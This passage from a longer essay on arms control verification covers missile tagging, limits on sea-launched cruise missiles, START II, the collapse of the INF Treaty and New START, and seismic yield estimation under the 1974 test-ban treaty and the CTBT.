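Fetter and Garwin proposed going further than production numbers. Suppose a treaty allows 100 missiles, and inspectors find 30 at one base in January, 40 at a second in June and 50 at a third in December. The total of 120 does not prove a violation, because some missiles may have moved between visits and been counted twice. Inspecting all the bases on the same day would prevent double counting, but it would take a great many inspectors and reveal the location of the entire force.

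If the other side has supplied exactly 100 tags, one for each lawful missile, an inspector who finds an untagged missile has found a violation, without having to locate or count the rest of the force. The tags turn the ceiling of 100 into a class ban on untagged missiles.

The tags must be very hard to copy or to move from one missile to another. One method is to blow glitter into a layer of epoxy on the weapon. The flakes settle in a random three-dimensional pattern, which inspectors photograph and compare with the original on later visits. The pattern can be public because the owner still could not reproduce it. Fetter and Garwin would tag a tank's turret rather than its fender, which the crew could unbolt and put on another tank. Mobile missiles travel in canisters, and a tagged canister could similarly carry one missile after another unless a seal showed that somebody had opened it.

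Their worked example has 100 untagged missiles hidden in an area where lawful missiles operate. Each inspection covers 1 per cent of the area, and inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of finding any particular missile that is there. After four inspections a year for two years, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.2)^(100 × 8) ≈ 80 per cent

The number of lawful missiles does not appear in the formula, so a ceiling of 1,000 would be as easy to check in this respect as a ceiling of ten. As with a ban, the result depends on how many missiles are hidden and how widely they are scattered. With ten untagged missiles, the chance of detection falls to about 15 per cent. If all 100 were in one place, eight inspections would have only about an 8 per cent chance of including that place.

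Even with tags, an illegal reserve of missiles is more useful under a ceiling than under a ban, because crews can train on lawful missiles and factories can keep making parts. Tags also do not help if the parties disagree about what counts as a missile of the limited type.

Fetter and Garwin also acknowledged that a government with an untagged missile at a base would probably delay or refuse the inspection, because making an excuse would do less damage than letting inspectors photograph the missile. Other countries might then accept only an untagged missile as proof of cheating, although inspectors would almost never get to see one. The more realistic benefit of tagging is that a cheater would have to keep its illegal missiles away from every inspected repair shop and depot, and so would need a complete secret organisation to maintain them.

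START's negotiators considered tags and seals for mobile missiles but rejected them, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Monitoring Limits on Sea-Launched Cruise Missiles* (1992). The treaty instead used unique serial numbers, a simpler substitute that had much of the effect of tagging. The missiles' owner applied the numbers and could have painted the same one on two missiles. But inspectors knew where each number was supposed to be, so the owner would still have had to keep the second missile away from them.

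Researchers have since returned to tagging as a way to limit individual warheads, though countries may not let anyone attach a foreign device to their warheads. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, a study by Sandia National Laboratories and Princeton University, revives a proposal called the Buddy Tag, which is kept separate from the warhead. During a short-notice inspection, the host has to show one tag for each warhead.

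### Cruise missiles at sea

A sea-launched cruise missile is in effect a small pilotless jet. The American Tomahawk and the Soviet SS-N-21 could each carry a nuclear warhead about 2,500 km or more, and both fitted into an ordinary torpedo tube. The Soviet Union wanted START to limit them. The United States refused, saying that nobody had found an acceptable way to monitor the limits.

The INF Treaty had already banned a nearly identical land-based missile without much difficulty, because it also prohibited conventional versions and every launcher. At sea, the United States intended to keep its conventional Tomahawks and planned to buy 975 for attacking land targets and 527 for attacking ships. These differed from the nuclear version mainly in the front section, so a ban on nuclear missiles alone would have left hundreds of permitted look-alikes on the same ships. A writer in the Naval Submarine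 League's magazine, *The Submarine Review*, thought limits would be nearly unverifiable unless they banned sea-launched cruise missiles of every type and range.

Several scientists were more hopeful. Thomas (1989), in *Verification of limits on long-range nuclear SLCMs*, found that much the same inspections would serve for either a limit or a ban. Inspectors would monitor the production and maintenance of the long-range missiles that remained lawful, including all the conventional ones. They would tag these missiles and check the tags when the missiles came ashore for maintenance, which would avoid frequent searches of ships and submarines. Any untagged missile would be illegal in either case, but some tagged missiles would be nuclear under a limit, while all would be conventional under a ban.

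Lewis, Ride and Townsend (1989), in *Dispelling myths about verification of sea-launched cruise missiles*, used a total ban on nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles to show how effective inspection might work. They accepted that the missiles were small, came from ordinary-looking factories and resembled conventional ones, but argued that secretly making and deploying them would be harder than most people assumed.

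The Office of Technology Assessment was less confident. It concluded that inspections could monitor which missiles ships carried from day to day, perhaps with searches on board, but could not detect a secret stockpile or a small number of illegal deployments. Ballistic missiles have to pass through a few large plants, such as Votkinsk, where inspectors can wait for them, but cruise missiles do not. A cheating country could attach warheads in any number of workshops, take spare parts from lawful air-launched missiles, and test the assembled missiles by flying them in circles over a remote site. It could then load them onto ships in port within hours.

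These conclusions are closer than they sound, because Lewis, Ride and Townsend asked whether cheating would be difficult, while the Office of Technology Assessment asked whether a determined government could manage it anyway. The office agreed that inspections would push cheating into hidden facilities and make it riskier and more expensive. Whether this is good enough depends on how many hidden missiles would matter. Some analysts feared that a few dozen could destroy American command centres in a surprise attack, and no inspection scheme would reliably have found so few. Others doubted that Moscow could get several submarines into position and fire slow missiles without anyone noticing. Inspections look much better if only a violation involving hundreds of missiles would matter.

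A complete ban on nuclear-armed cruise missiles would have let inspectors use more powerful radiation detectors than a limit would. Inspectors can identify a nuclear warhead by its radiation, and in an experiment on the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, researchers concluded that they could have detected one through the launch tube from four or five metres away. Their measurements also revealed something about the warhead's design. Under a limit, the missiles' owner would want to restrict the detectors to protect such secrets, whereas a ban would leave no lawful cruise missile warheads to protect.

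The office also examined several narrower rules.

| Rule for nuclear missiles at sea | How the other side could check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ban them completely | Inspect factories, depots and ships | Conventional missiles share most of the parts |
| Ban them on surface ships only | Inspect surface ships | Submarines could still carry large numbers |
| Limit the launchers | Count launch tubes by satellite | The same tubes fire conventional and air-defence missiles |
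| Assign a fixed number to each type of ship | Count the ships by satellite | The real load could be higher |
| Declare a maximum | Use satellites and spies | Neither side has a right to inspect |

The ban on nuclear missiles on surface ships would have spared both navies inspections of their submarines. It would also have reduced the temptation to cheat. A country that could lawfully put nuclear missiles on submarines would gain little by hiding a few more on a cruiser. A violation would have to be large to be worthwhile, and large violations are easier to detect.

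Besides arguing that limits could not be verified, the Navy did not want Soviet inspectors on its ships, and it had a policy of never confirming or denying that a particular ship carried nuclear weapons. It also considered the missiles useful, and the Joint Chiefs believed that the United States led in cruise missile technology. A 1989 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Political and technical verification issues of limitations on sea-launched cruise missiles*, found no technical barrier to verification as such. It recommended that the Navy defend the missiles on the grounds that they were useful and stop arguing that limits could not be verified.

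### From 880 missiles to none

In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep sea-launched cruise missiles out of START. Instead, each would declare every year how many nuclear-armed ones with a range above 600 km it planned to deploy, up to a maximum of 880. They called the declarations "politically binding", which meant that exceeding the number would not break a treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that 880 was more than the United States had planned to deploy and would not have constrained either country's programme. The main value of the declarations was that each government would learn something about the other's plans.

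After the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, American officials worried about who would control the thousands of smaller Soviet nuclear weapons. On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would remove all tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, including the nuclear Tomahawks. Gorbachev made a matching promise on 5 October. The office described the result as essentially the 1990 arrangement with a maximum of zero.

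This zero was much weaker than the INF Treaty's. It applied only to missiles at sea, so both countries could keep theirs in storage and build new ones. Fetter points out in *A Comprehensive Transparency Regime For Warheads and Fissile Materials* that the promises of 1991 were not legally binding and that neither side could verify that the other had kept them. Yet both countries soon took the missiles off their ships, after years of negotiation had produced only a ceiling higher than what the United States planned.

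The administration had refused limits on the grounds that it could not verify them, but it had now accepted a limit of zero without any verification. One explanation is that the earlier objection was partly an excuse, as the thesis's advice to the Navy suggests. But circumstances had also changed. By the autumn of 1991 a surprise attack by Soviet cruise missiles seemed remote, and much less likely than a Soviet officer losing control of a warhead. Bush may have decided that a few hidden missiles no longer mattered much.

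The United States gave up its nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles in stages. Ford (2020), in *Strengthening Deterrence and Reducing Nuclear Risks, Part II*, recounts that the Clinton administration ended the surface fleet's ability to carry nuclear weapons in 1994 but kept the stored Tomahawks available for submarines. The Obama administration decided in 2010 to retire them, and by 2013 the United States had dismantled all their warheads. Ford also writes that Russia did not keep all its promises from the early 1990s to eliminate shorter-range nuclear weapons. The United States had no inspection rights it could use to press the complaint.

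In 2018 the Trump administration announced plans for a new nuclear sea-launched cruise missile. A Pentagon paper that Ford introduces gives three main reasons: Russia had many more short-range nuclear weapons, it might use a few of them early in a regional war to end the fighting on its own terms, and American allies wanted reassurance. The paper adds that a better balance might make Russia more willing to negotiate about these weapons. The Biden administration tried to cancel the missile in 2022, but Congress kept funding it. The defence authorisation law for 2024 required the Pentagon to field it by September 2034, and in July 2025 Congress added $2 billion to speed up the work. The United States did not have to withdraw from a treaty to pursue the missile. But because it had dismantled the old warheads, it needed many years to regain a position it could have recovered in the 1990s by reloading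 its ships.

### START II's ban on multiple warheads

START II, which Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, signed in January 1993, combined a ceiling with a class ban. Each country would reduce its strategic warheads to between 3,000 and 3,500, and neither could keep land-based intercontinental missiles with more than one warhead. Submarines could still carry multiple-warhead missiles.

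The ban singled out land-based missiles because limiting each to one warhead would have removed much of the reward for striking first, even if the total number of warheads had stayed the same. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, with five warheads on every missile, and an attacker that aims two warheads at a silo has a 95 per cent chance of destroying it. The attacker can fire 40 missiles, destroy about 95 of the other side's 100 and have 60 left. If every missile has only one warhead, the attacker has to fire all 100 to hit 50 silos. It destroys about 48, leaving its victim with 52 missiles and itself with none.

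It would also have simplified the counting of land-based missiles, since finding a second warhead on any of them would have proved a violation. But the rules allowed states to meet the limits by taking warheads off existing missiles, and they dropped START I's requirement to destroy the platform that had held the extra ones. The Senate Intelligence Committee worried that Russia could put the warheads back, though it expected the ban on multiple warheads to make this concern moot eventually. That expectation was too optimistic, because a ban on a missile's load is easier to reverse than a ban on the missile itself, and a Minuteman III carrying one warhead would have been lawful even though it was designed for three.

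The ban never took effect. The US Senate approved START II in January 1996 by 87 votes to 4. The Russian parliament delayed its vote several times in protest at American military action in Iraq and Kosovo. It approved the treaty only in April 2000 and attached conditions, chiefly that the United States stay in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement limiting missile defences. The United States left that treaty on 13 June 2002, and Russia declared the next day that START II no longer bound it. The dispute was over missile defence and had little to do with whether START II used a ban or a ceiling.

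George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin had signed a simpler agreement in May 2002. It limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads and let each decide which missiles would carry them. Although the agreement did not require this, the United States had retired its last MX by September 2005. Russia kept some of its ten-warhead missiles and later introduced the Yars, a land-based missile that carries several warheads and can be moved by truck.

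## How the INF ban and the New START ceilings ended

The United States left the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019, after accusing Russia of fielding a cruise missile that the treaty banned. New START's ceilings lasted as long as the treaty allowed, expiring on 5 February 2026, but Russia had stopped exchanging data about its forces three years earlier, and by the end the United States could not say for certain that Russia was keeping to them.

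### The 9M729

Russia launches the missile in question, the 9M729, from a truck. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives its range as roughly 2,500 km, well within the range the INF Treaty banned. According to the Congressional Research Service, American intelligence believes Russia began developing it in secret, probably by the mid-2000s, and had finished flight-testing it by 2015.

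In November 2018 Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had disguised the tests. Russia first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 km, which the treaty allowed on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to a range under 500 km, as if testing a lawful short-range weapon. Neither test showed a violation by itself, but Russia combined the results to develop a truck-launched missile that it knew could fly farther than the treaty allowed.

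American officials noticed suspicious Russian activity as early as 2008, raised it with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in July 2014. They did not name the missile involved until late 2017, so outsiders had to guess. *The INF Treaty and New START* (Schneider, 2026) reprints Schneider's February 2014 article, which said the missile was "almost certainly" the R-500. The State Department later said the R-500 was a different missile.

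Russia at first would not acknowledge that the missile existed. After Washington named it, Russian officials admitted it existed but said that its longest flight, in September 2017, had covered less than 480 km. By December 2018, American intelligence sources were reporting that Russia had four battalions with nearly 100 missiles, including spares.

The two governments made a last attempt to settle the matter in Geneva in January 2019. According to press reports, Russian diplomats offered to display the missile and show that it could not reach the banned ranges. In return, they wanted the United States to show that the launchers at its missile defence site in Romania could not be converted to fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment. A week later, Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign military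 attachés and the press. American and NATO officials stayed away, arguing that nobody could judge a missile's range by looking at its canister. They had a point, since the treaty's ban depended on range. Both countries suspended the treaty on 2 February, and the American withdrawal took effect six months later.

### 1,550 warheads without inspectors

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also set a limit of 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that this limit was meant to discourage breakout.

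New START inspections stopped in March 2020 and never resumed. In early 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine, and that future talks would have to include Britain and France. Russia stopped sending data, notifications and flight-test measurements, and the United States responded in kind. But Putin said Russia would stay within the treaty's limits.

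The last official Russian figure, from September 2022, was 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the ceiling. In January 2025 the State Department reported that it could not determine whether Russia had complied during the previous year. It was confident that Russia had not gone far above the limits, but thought Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of the year.

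Outside analysts could not determine with certainty whether Russia had stayed within the old New START limit of 1,550 warheads either. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that in March 2026 Russia had about 892 warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarines. The total of 1,596 is 3 per cent above the limit, without counting bombers. Yet they also write that Russia appears to have stayed below it. The two statements are compatible only because the estimate is too rough to reveal an excess of 46 warheads. The same counting problem arose in the SALT and START debates, but here it concerns a force that inspectors had once been able to check.

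The United States appears to have handled the two violations very differently. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 30 nuclear warheads for the 9M729. That missile led to the end of the INF Treaty, whereas exceeding New START's limit by 30 warheads, or about 2 per cent, might have led only to a brief mention in a compliance report.

### Since the ceilings expired

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing New START's main limits for a year after it expired, without verification. President Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but the United States had not formally answered when the treaty expired. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that negotiators in Abu Dhabi also discussed an informal six-month arrangement, which a Russian spokesman confirmed but American officials did not. The United States then rejected Putin's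 offer, and Trump called for a new and better treaty.

On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would still observe the limits as long as the United States did. In June Schneider, a critic of New START, wrote that the United States also appeared to be observing them. Both countries seem to have kept to the ceilings for at least some months, though neither was obliged to.

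Both could exceed them fairly quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many warheads each side could add to its existing missiles and bombers:

| Where the warheads would go | United States | Russia | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 | Probably years |
| Submarines | 400 to 500 | 200 to 300 | Many months |
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds | Days or weeks |

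The submarine figure for the United States could in theory reach 900, but only if every missile were fully loaded, and commanders could then not fire a missile without using all its warheads. If both countries added as many warheads as they could, their deployed forces would nearly double.

It is harder to tell whether either has started. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported, five days after the treaty expired, that the US Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. That seems too early, because the United States had closed four launch tubes on each submarine to comply with New START, and Congress had provided $62 million to reopen them, but only after 1 March. The Federation of American Scientists expected the work to take several months, if not years. Liang's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reported that by September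 Congress had also ordered the Pentagon to plan for adding warheads to Minuteman missiles, but senior officials had not said whether the deployed strategic force would grow.

No one has negotiated a replacement. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that it set no timetable. The association's editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) urged the three countries, with Britain and France, to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they negotiate, which would cap each country's forces at their current size.

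### Whether zero made the INF Treaty brittle

Under a ban, a single type of missile puts a country in full breach, however little the missile matters militarily. James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, told the Senate in early 2017 that Russia's violation would not give it a "significant military advantage". By Nitze's standard of military significance, the United States could have tolerated the violation. In October 2018, however, Mattis called the situation "untenable". He had warned from the start that tolerating the violation could undermine other arms control agreements, a concern largely separate from the military effect of 100 cruise missiles.

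Still, the breach did not force the United States to leave the INF Treaty. Washington stayed in for five years after publicly accusing Russia, under two presidents, while it tried to persuade Russia to give up the missile. In December 2017 the Trump administration approved sanctions and began research on a conventional missile, which the treaty allowed as long as the missile was not tested or built. It decided to withdraw ten months later. The apparent overshoot of the New START ceilings was much easier to tolerate because it was uncertain, possibly brief, and occurred when the treaty had little more than a year left.

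The ban also left the two sides nothing to negotiate except the destruction of Russia's 9M729 missiles. If each side had been allowed 100 missiles, Russia could have declared its 9M729s and the United States could have built a matching force. Blair and Schwartz similarly suggested in 2018 that allowing limited numbers of missiles might have saved the treaty.

Moscow probably would not have wanted an equal ceiling. Russian officials had complained about the treaty since 2007, when Sergei Ivanov, who had recently been defence minister, called it a mistake and a relic of the Cold War. The chief of the general staff threatened to leave it unless Washington cut back its missile defence plans, and letting Russia keep cruise missiles, however many, would not have met that demand. Schneider thinks that Russia cheated instead of withdrawing because withdrawal would have brought international criticism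 and freed the United States to build missiles too. If he is right, Russia valued the ban on American missiles and wanted to escape only its own obligations. An equal ceiling would have legalised the Russian missiles but also allowed American ones back into Europe, which the Soviet Union had spent the 1980s trying to prevent.

A ceiling would not have settled the argument about range either. Russia insisted that the 9M729 flew less than 500 km, and it could have used the same claim to leave the missile out of its count under a ceiling on longer-range missiles. Russia would have had less reason to lie under a ceiling, but only if it wanted no more missiles than the ceiling allowed.

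#### China and the range band

The INF Treaty bound the United States and Russia but not China, which had built a large force of missiles in the banned ranges. Under the ban, the United States had to choose between having no such missiles and withdrawing. A ceiling of even a few hundred would have allowed it to station some in Asia without leaving the treaty.

But New START ran into the same objection, even though the two governments could in principle have raised its limits to allow for China's growth. The day after the treaty expired, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference that a bilateral treaty was "simply inappropriate" when the United States faced several nuclear powers, RFE/RL reported. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) quotes him as also dismissing the treaty's limits as "no longer relevant". Instead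 of raising the limits, the United States wanted to include China in the next treaty, but China refused to join.

An equal ceiling would be hard to agree on in such talks because China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States or Russia. A ceiling at their level would let China build up, much as the equal limit on shorter-range missiles would have let the United States build up in 1987. A ceiling at China's level would require very deep cuts from the other two. Trump described a version of this problem on the morning of the Shenzhen summit, when he said the Chinese were willing to stop building if he gave up 2,000 weapons. China has more medium-range missiles than the other two, so it would have to give up the most under a ban on them.

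The range band was also inflexible in a technical sense, because a ballistic missile that had once flown more than 5,500 km in a test fell outside the ban even if its likely targets were in Europe. Schneider complained about the RS-26 on these grounds. He thought Russia had designed it to replace the SS-20, and he classed it as a circumvention, meaning that it exploited a gap in the rules without breaking them. The American government treated the RS-26 as an intercontinental missile. A ceiling with the same boundary would have had the same gap, although New START's limit would have covered a deployed RS-26.

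The parties could adapt the INF Treaty's inspection rules when both wanted to, even without a formal procedure. In December 1993 Russia refused to let American inspectors use all their usual procedures on a missile leaving Votkinsk. Schneider recounts that the two sides eventually settled the matter by replacing the right to image a canister's contents with a right to "selective imaging". He objects, perhaps rightly, that this amended the treaty without the Senate's consent. They could not have relaxed the central rule in this way, because allowing even a few missiles would have turned the ban into a ceiling.

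#### What the ban did better

No inspectors were checking for banned INF missiles in 2014 or counting New START warheads in 2024. In both cases, the United States relied on national technical means and other intelligence. It found that Russia had tested a missile prohibited by the INF Treaty, but it could say only that Russia might have slightly exceeded New START's warhead limit.

Some of that difference comes from the weapons. A new missile needs years of flight tests, which satellites and radars can observe, while an extra warhead is hidden under a nose cone. But the ban itself also mattered, because American analysts did not need to know how many 9M729s Russia had to judge that it was in violation.

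The charge was also clear enough for American allies. In June 2019 NATO defence ministers called on Russia to return to compliance and did not ask for a compromise that would let it keep some of the missiles. The public had less evidence to judge by, because Washington kept most of it secret and Russia could keep denying the missile's alleged range. But a definite charge did not persuade Russia to comply. By contrast, Russia and the United States could apparently keep observing New START's numerical limits without a treaty.

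| | INF Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|
| In force | June 1988 to August 2019 | February 2011 to February 2026 |
| End date in the text | None | 10 years, with one extension of up to five |
| Immediate reason for its end | US withdrawal over the 9M729 | Expiry without a successor |
| State of inspections by then | Ended in 2001, as planned | Stopped in 2020 |
| Suspected Russian violation | A prohibited missile | Perhaps a few warheads too many |

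The INF ban lasted 31 years, about twice as long as New START, but this is only weak evidence against the claim that bans are brittle, because New START could not have lasted more than 15 years. An end date lets a ceiling expire without any party having to withdraw. It also forces the parties to argue over renewal on a fixed schedule, whatever the state of relations. Biden and Putin extended New START in 2021, two weeks after Biden took office and days before it was due to expire. By 2026 relations were much worse and the treaty allowed no further extension.

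The number of parties to a treaty probably matters more to its survival than whether it sets the limit at zero. A two-party treaty ends when one party leaves, whereas a ban with many members can survive losing some, as the ban on anti-personnel mines has. A clear violation also contributed to the end of the INF Treaty, though not of New START, but both ended when Washington and Moscow no longer thought that fixing them was worth the concessions required.

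### The missiles that came back

The United States tested a ground-launched Tomahawk cruise missile on 18 August 2019, sixteen days after leaving the INF Treaty. It could do so quickly because the Navy had never stopped using Tomahawks. The Pentagon said the launcher was a Mk 41, though configured differently from the ones in Romania that Russia had complained about. The test made Russia's complaint seem less far-fetched but did not prove it.

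In 2019 Putin promised not to deploy missiles of the banned ranges unless the United States did so first. On 4 August 2025 Russia's foreign ministry declared that Russia no longer considered itself bound by this promise, citing American deployments in Asia and plans for Europe. The promise meant little by then, because Russia had already fired a new medium-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine and, according to the United States, had deployed the 9M729 before Putin made the promise.

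| Missile | First deployment or use | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Russian 9M729 | Deployed by late 2017, before the treaty ended | Ukraine counted 23 firings between August and October 2025 |
| American ground-launched Tomahawk | Launchers sent to the Philippines in April 2024 | In July 2024 Washington and Berlin announced deployments in Germany from 2026 |
| Russian Oreshnik | Fired at Ukraine in November 2024 | A Russian video appeared to show it in Belarus in December 2025 |

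The Pentagon believes Russia based the Oreshnik on the RS-26, the missile that had stayed just outside the ban. The Oreshnik can carry at least six re-entry vehicles, twice as many as the SS-20. Putin has called the version used in Ukraine non-nuclear, but American officials think Russia could refit it with nuclear warheads.

The Soviet Union destroyed its last INF missile in May 1991. According to the United States, Russia started work on a new one a little over 13 years later and fielded it about 26 years after the last was destroyed. The United States had no deployed missile of this kind for about 33 years. After the ban ended, it took nearly five years to send launchers abroad, although it already had the missile. Under New START the comparable delay could be days, because the bombs and cruise missiles for American bombers are in storage, many at the bomber bases.

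A destroyed class of weapons can stay gone for decades, but in large part because governments don't want it back. Russia began work on the 9M729 missile while the INF ban was in force, and the United States moved to bring back missiles of this class as soon as the ban ended. After that, the ban's remaining effect was mostly a delay, since it takes time to build launchers, train crews and find allies willing to host them.

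The American missiles that have returned carry conventional warheads, unlike the Pershing IIs and cruise missiles of the 1980s. That may change, because in 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence policy bill recommended authorising new ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, a category the United States gave up in the early 1990s.

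## Nuclear tests: a 150-kiloton limit and a complete ban

Nuclear testing is an activity rather than a weapon, but governments have tried both capping and banning it. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size. The United States has accused a rival of violating each treaty when it was not yet in force and its procedures for settling such disputes were not yet available.

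The 1974 treaty let designers keep testing new warheads, with no limit on the number of tests, as long as each explosion stayed under 150 kilotons. Designers could not always predict a yield exactly, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. This allowance was sensible, but the governments could still disagree about which breaches were slight.

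### From a tremor to a yield

American seismologists had to judge Soviet tests from far away. An underground explosion shakes the ground, and stations in other countries record its magnitude. The usual formula for turning magnitude into yield is

m = a + b log *Y*

where *m* is the magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. The constant *a* is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion at that site, and *b* is how much the magnitude rises when the yield goes up tenfold. Magnitude is thus a proxy for yield, much as training compute is a proxy for what an AI model can do.

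Both constants depend on the site. The rock deep under the Nevada test site is hot and absorbs much of the signal. The rock under the main Soviet site, Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is older and colder and absorbs less of the signal. The table uses values common in the seismological literature.

| | Nevada | Semipalatinsk |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 3.92 | 4.45 |
| *b* | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Magnitude of a 150-kiloton test | 5.68 | 6.08 |

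An analyst who put the Soviet magnitude of 6.08 into the Nevada formula would estimate a lawful test at about 460 kilotons, three times the limit.

American officials knew about this difference, which they called the bias between the sites, and corrected for it. But a small mistake in the correction still matters because the scale is logarithmic. Suppose they set *a* for Semipalatinsk at 4.25 instead of 4.45. A test of exactly 150 kilotons would then appear to be

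150 × 10^(0.2 / 0.75) ≈ 277 kilotons

An error of 0.2 in *a*, less than 5 per cent, makes the estimated yield 85 per cent too high. The same error would affect every test at the site, so averaging more tests would not remove it. An error of the same size in the other direction would make a 277-kiloton test appear to be 150 kilotons.

### The "likely violation"

The Reagan administration charged the Soviet Union with a "likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit. Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, recalls that the agencies were evenly divided that year. The arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs and the office of the defence secretary thought the Soviets had probably cheated, while the State Department, the Department of Energy and the CIA did not. Reagan broke the tie in favour of the charge.

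The disagreement was over how much to correct for the bias. Two geophysicists, Jack Evernden and Lynn Sykes, had argued for a larger correction than the government was using, and later measurements supported them. Hafemeister believes politics influenced the 1987 decision, because a charge of cheating relieved the pressure on Washington to accept Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban. His department was on the losing side, so he is not neutral, but the government did drop the charge in 1990.

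Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts that arguments over Soviet cheating had meanwhile left the treaty stuck in the Senate. The delay was partly self-defeating, because the two countries were to exchange geological data and the yields of some past tests only after ratification, and this information would have helped to determine *a*.

The two countries broke this circularity in 1988 by each measuring one of the other's tests on site. In August a Soviet team measured an explosion in Nevada, and in September an American team measured one at Semipalatinsk. The Americans used a method called CORRTEX, in which a crew lowers a cable into the ground close to the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it is crushed shows how powerful the explosion was. This measurement does not depend on how well the rock carries signals to distant stations. Once analysts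 know *Y* independently, they can compare it with the magnitude those stations recorded and work out *a*.

In June 1990 the two governments signed a new protocol that made this kind of access routine. Each side could measure the other's tests on site if the planned yield was above 50 kilotons, inspect the site if it was above 35, and record the larger tests at seismic stations inside the other's territory. The treaty came into force that December, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last declared test, so American teams never used the protocol to measure a Soviet test.

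Verifying the 150-kiloton limit took 16 years and required foreign scientists to work on site at a nuclear test. Once the Soviets allowed the measurements, the limit proved easier to verify than many in Washington had believed.

### Listening for any explosion

Under a complete ban, an analyst only has to show that a nuclear explosion happened, not whether it was 140 kilotons or 160, so an error of 0.2 in *a* hardly matters. But she must distinguish the explosion from the earthquakes and mining blasts that stations record all the time. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction and tends to produce strong compressional waves, while an earthquake usually produces stronger shear waves. Radioactive gas leaking from the ground is better evidence, because neither an earthquake nor a chemical explosion produces it.

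The CTBT set up an International Monitoring System to collect this evidence. Its stations around the world record shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. In February 2026 the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO (2026), reported that 307 of the planned 337 facilities were certified and operating. It said the system could identify events consistent with nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, which is one three-hundredth of the 1974 limit.

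According to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira's *Nuclear Testing* (2026), the system detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Most estimates put the first, in 2006, below one kiloton, so the system has detected at least one fairly small explosion. These detections are weaker evidence that the system would catch cheating, because North Korea never signed the treaty and announced its tests, and so had little reason to muffle them.

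The network can be more sensitive where countries have tested before, because analysts can compare a new signal with records of old explosions. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2020 estimate by two experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, that such comparisons might reveal explosions of a few tons or less. Proving what caused such a small signal is harder than detecting it.

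Inspectors could look for that proof at a suspected test site, but the CTBT allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force. That requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The treaty still has very wide support, with 188 signatures by October 2026 according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) and 179 ratifications according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026).

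Although the ban has no legal force, it has coincided with a near-complete halt in testing. Countries had set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before 1996. Since the treaty opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested (Congressional Research Service, 2025), and India and Pakistan stopped in 1998. The treaty does not explain all of this decline, because the United States, Russia and Britain had stopped testing before they signed it. The 1974 ceiling, by contrast, was never meant to end testing, since it allowed tests of up to 150 kilotons.

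### What counts as zero

Article I of the CTBT prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion. The United States interprets this as a ban on any test that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, in which each generation of splitting atoms sets off a larger one. Weapons laboratories may still use chemical explosives to compress plutonium if the chain reaction dies out. The United States conducts these tests, called subcritical experiments, in Nevada.

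A hydronuclear test goes slightly further than a subcritical experiment: the chain reaction grows for a moment and releases a small amount of nuclear energy, perhaps less than the chemical explosive does. This is a violation by the American standard. A subcritical experiment is permitted but hard to distinguish from a hydronuclear test, because both take place in tunnels at the same sites and neither would shake the ground enough for a distant station to tell them apart.

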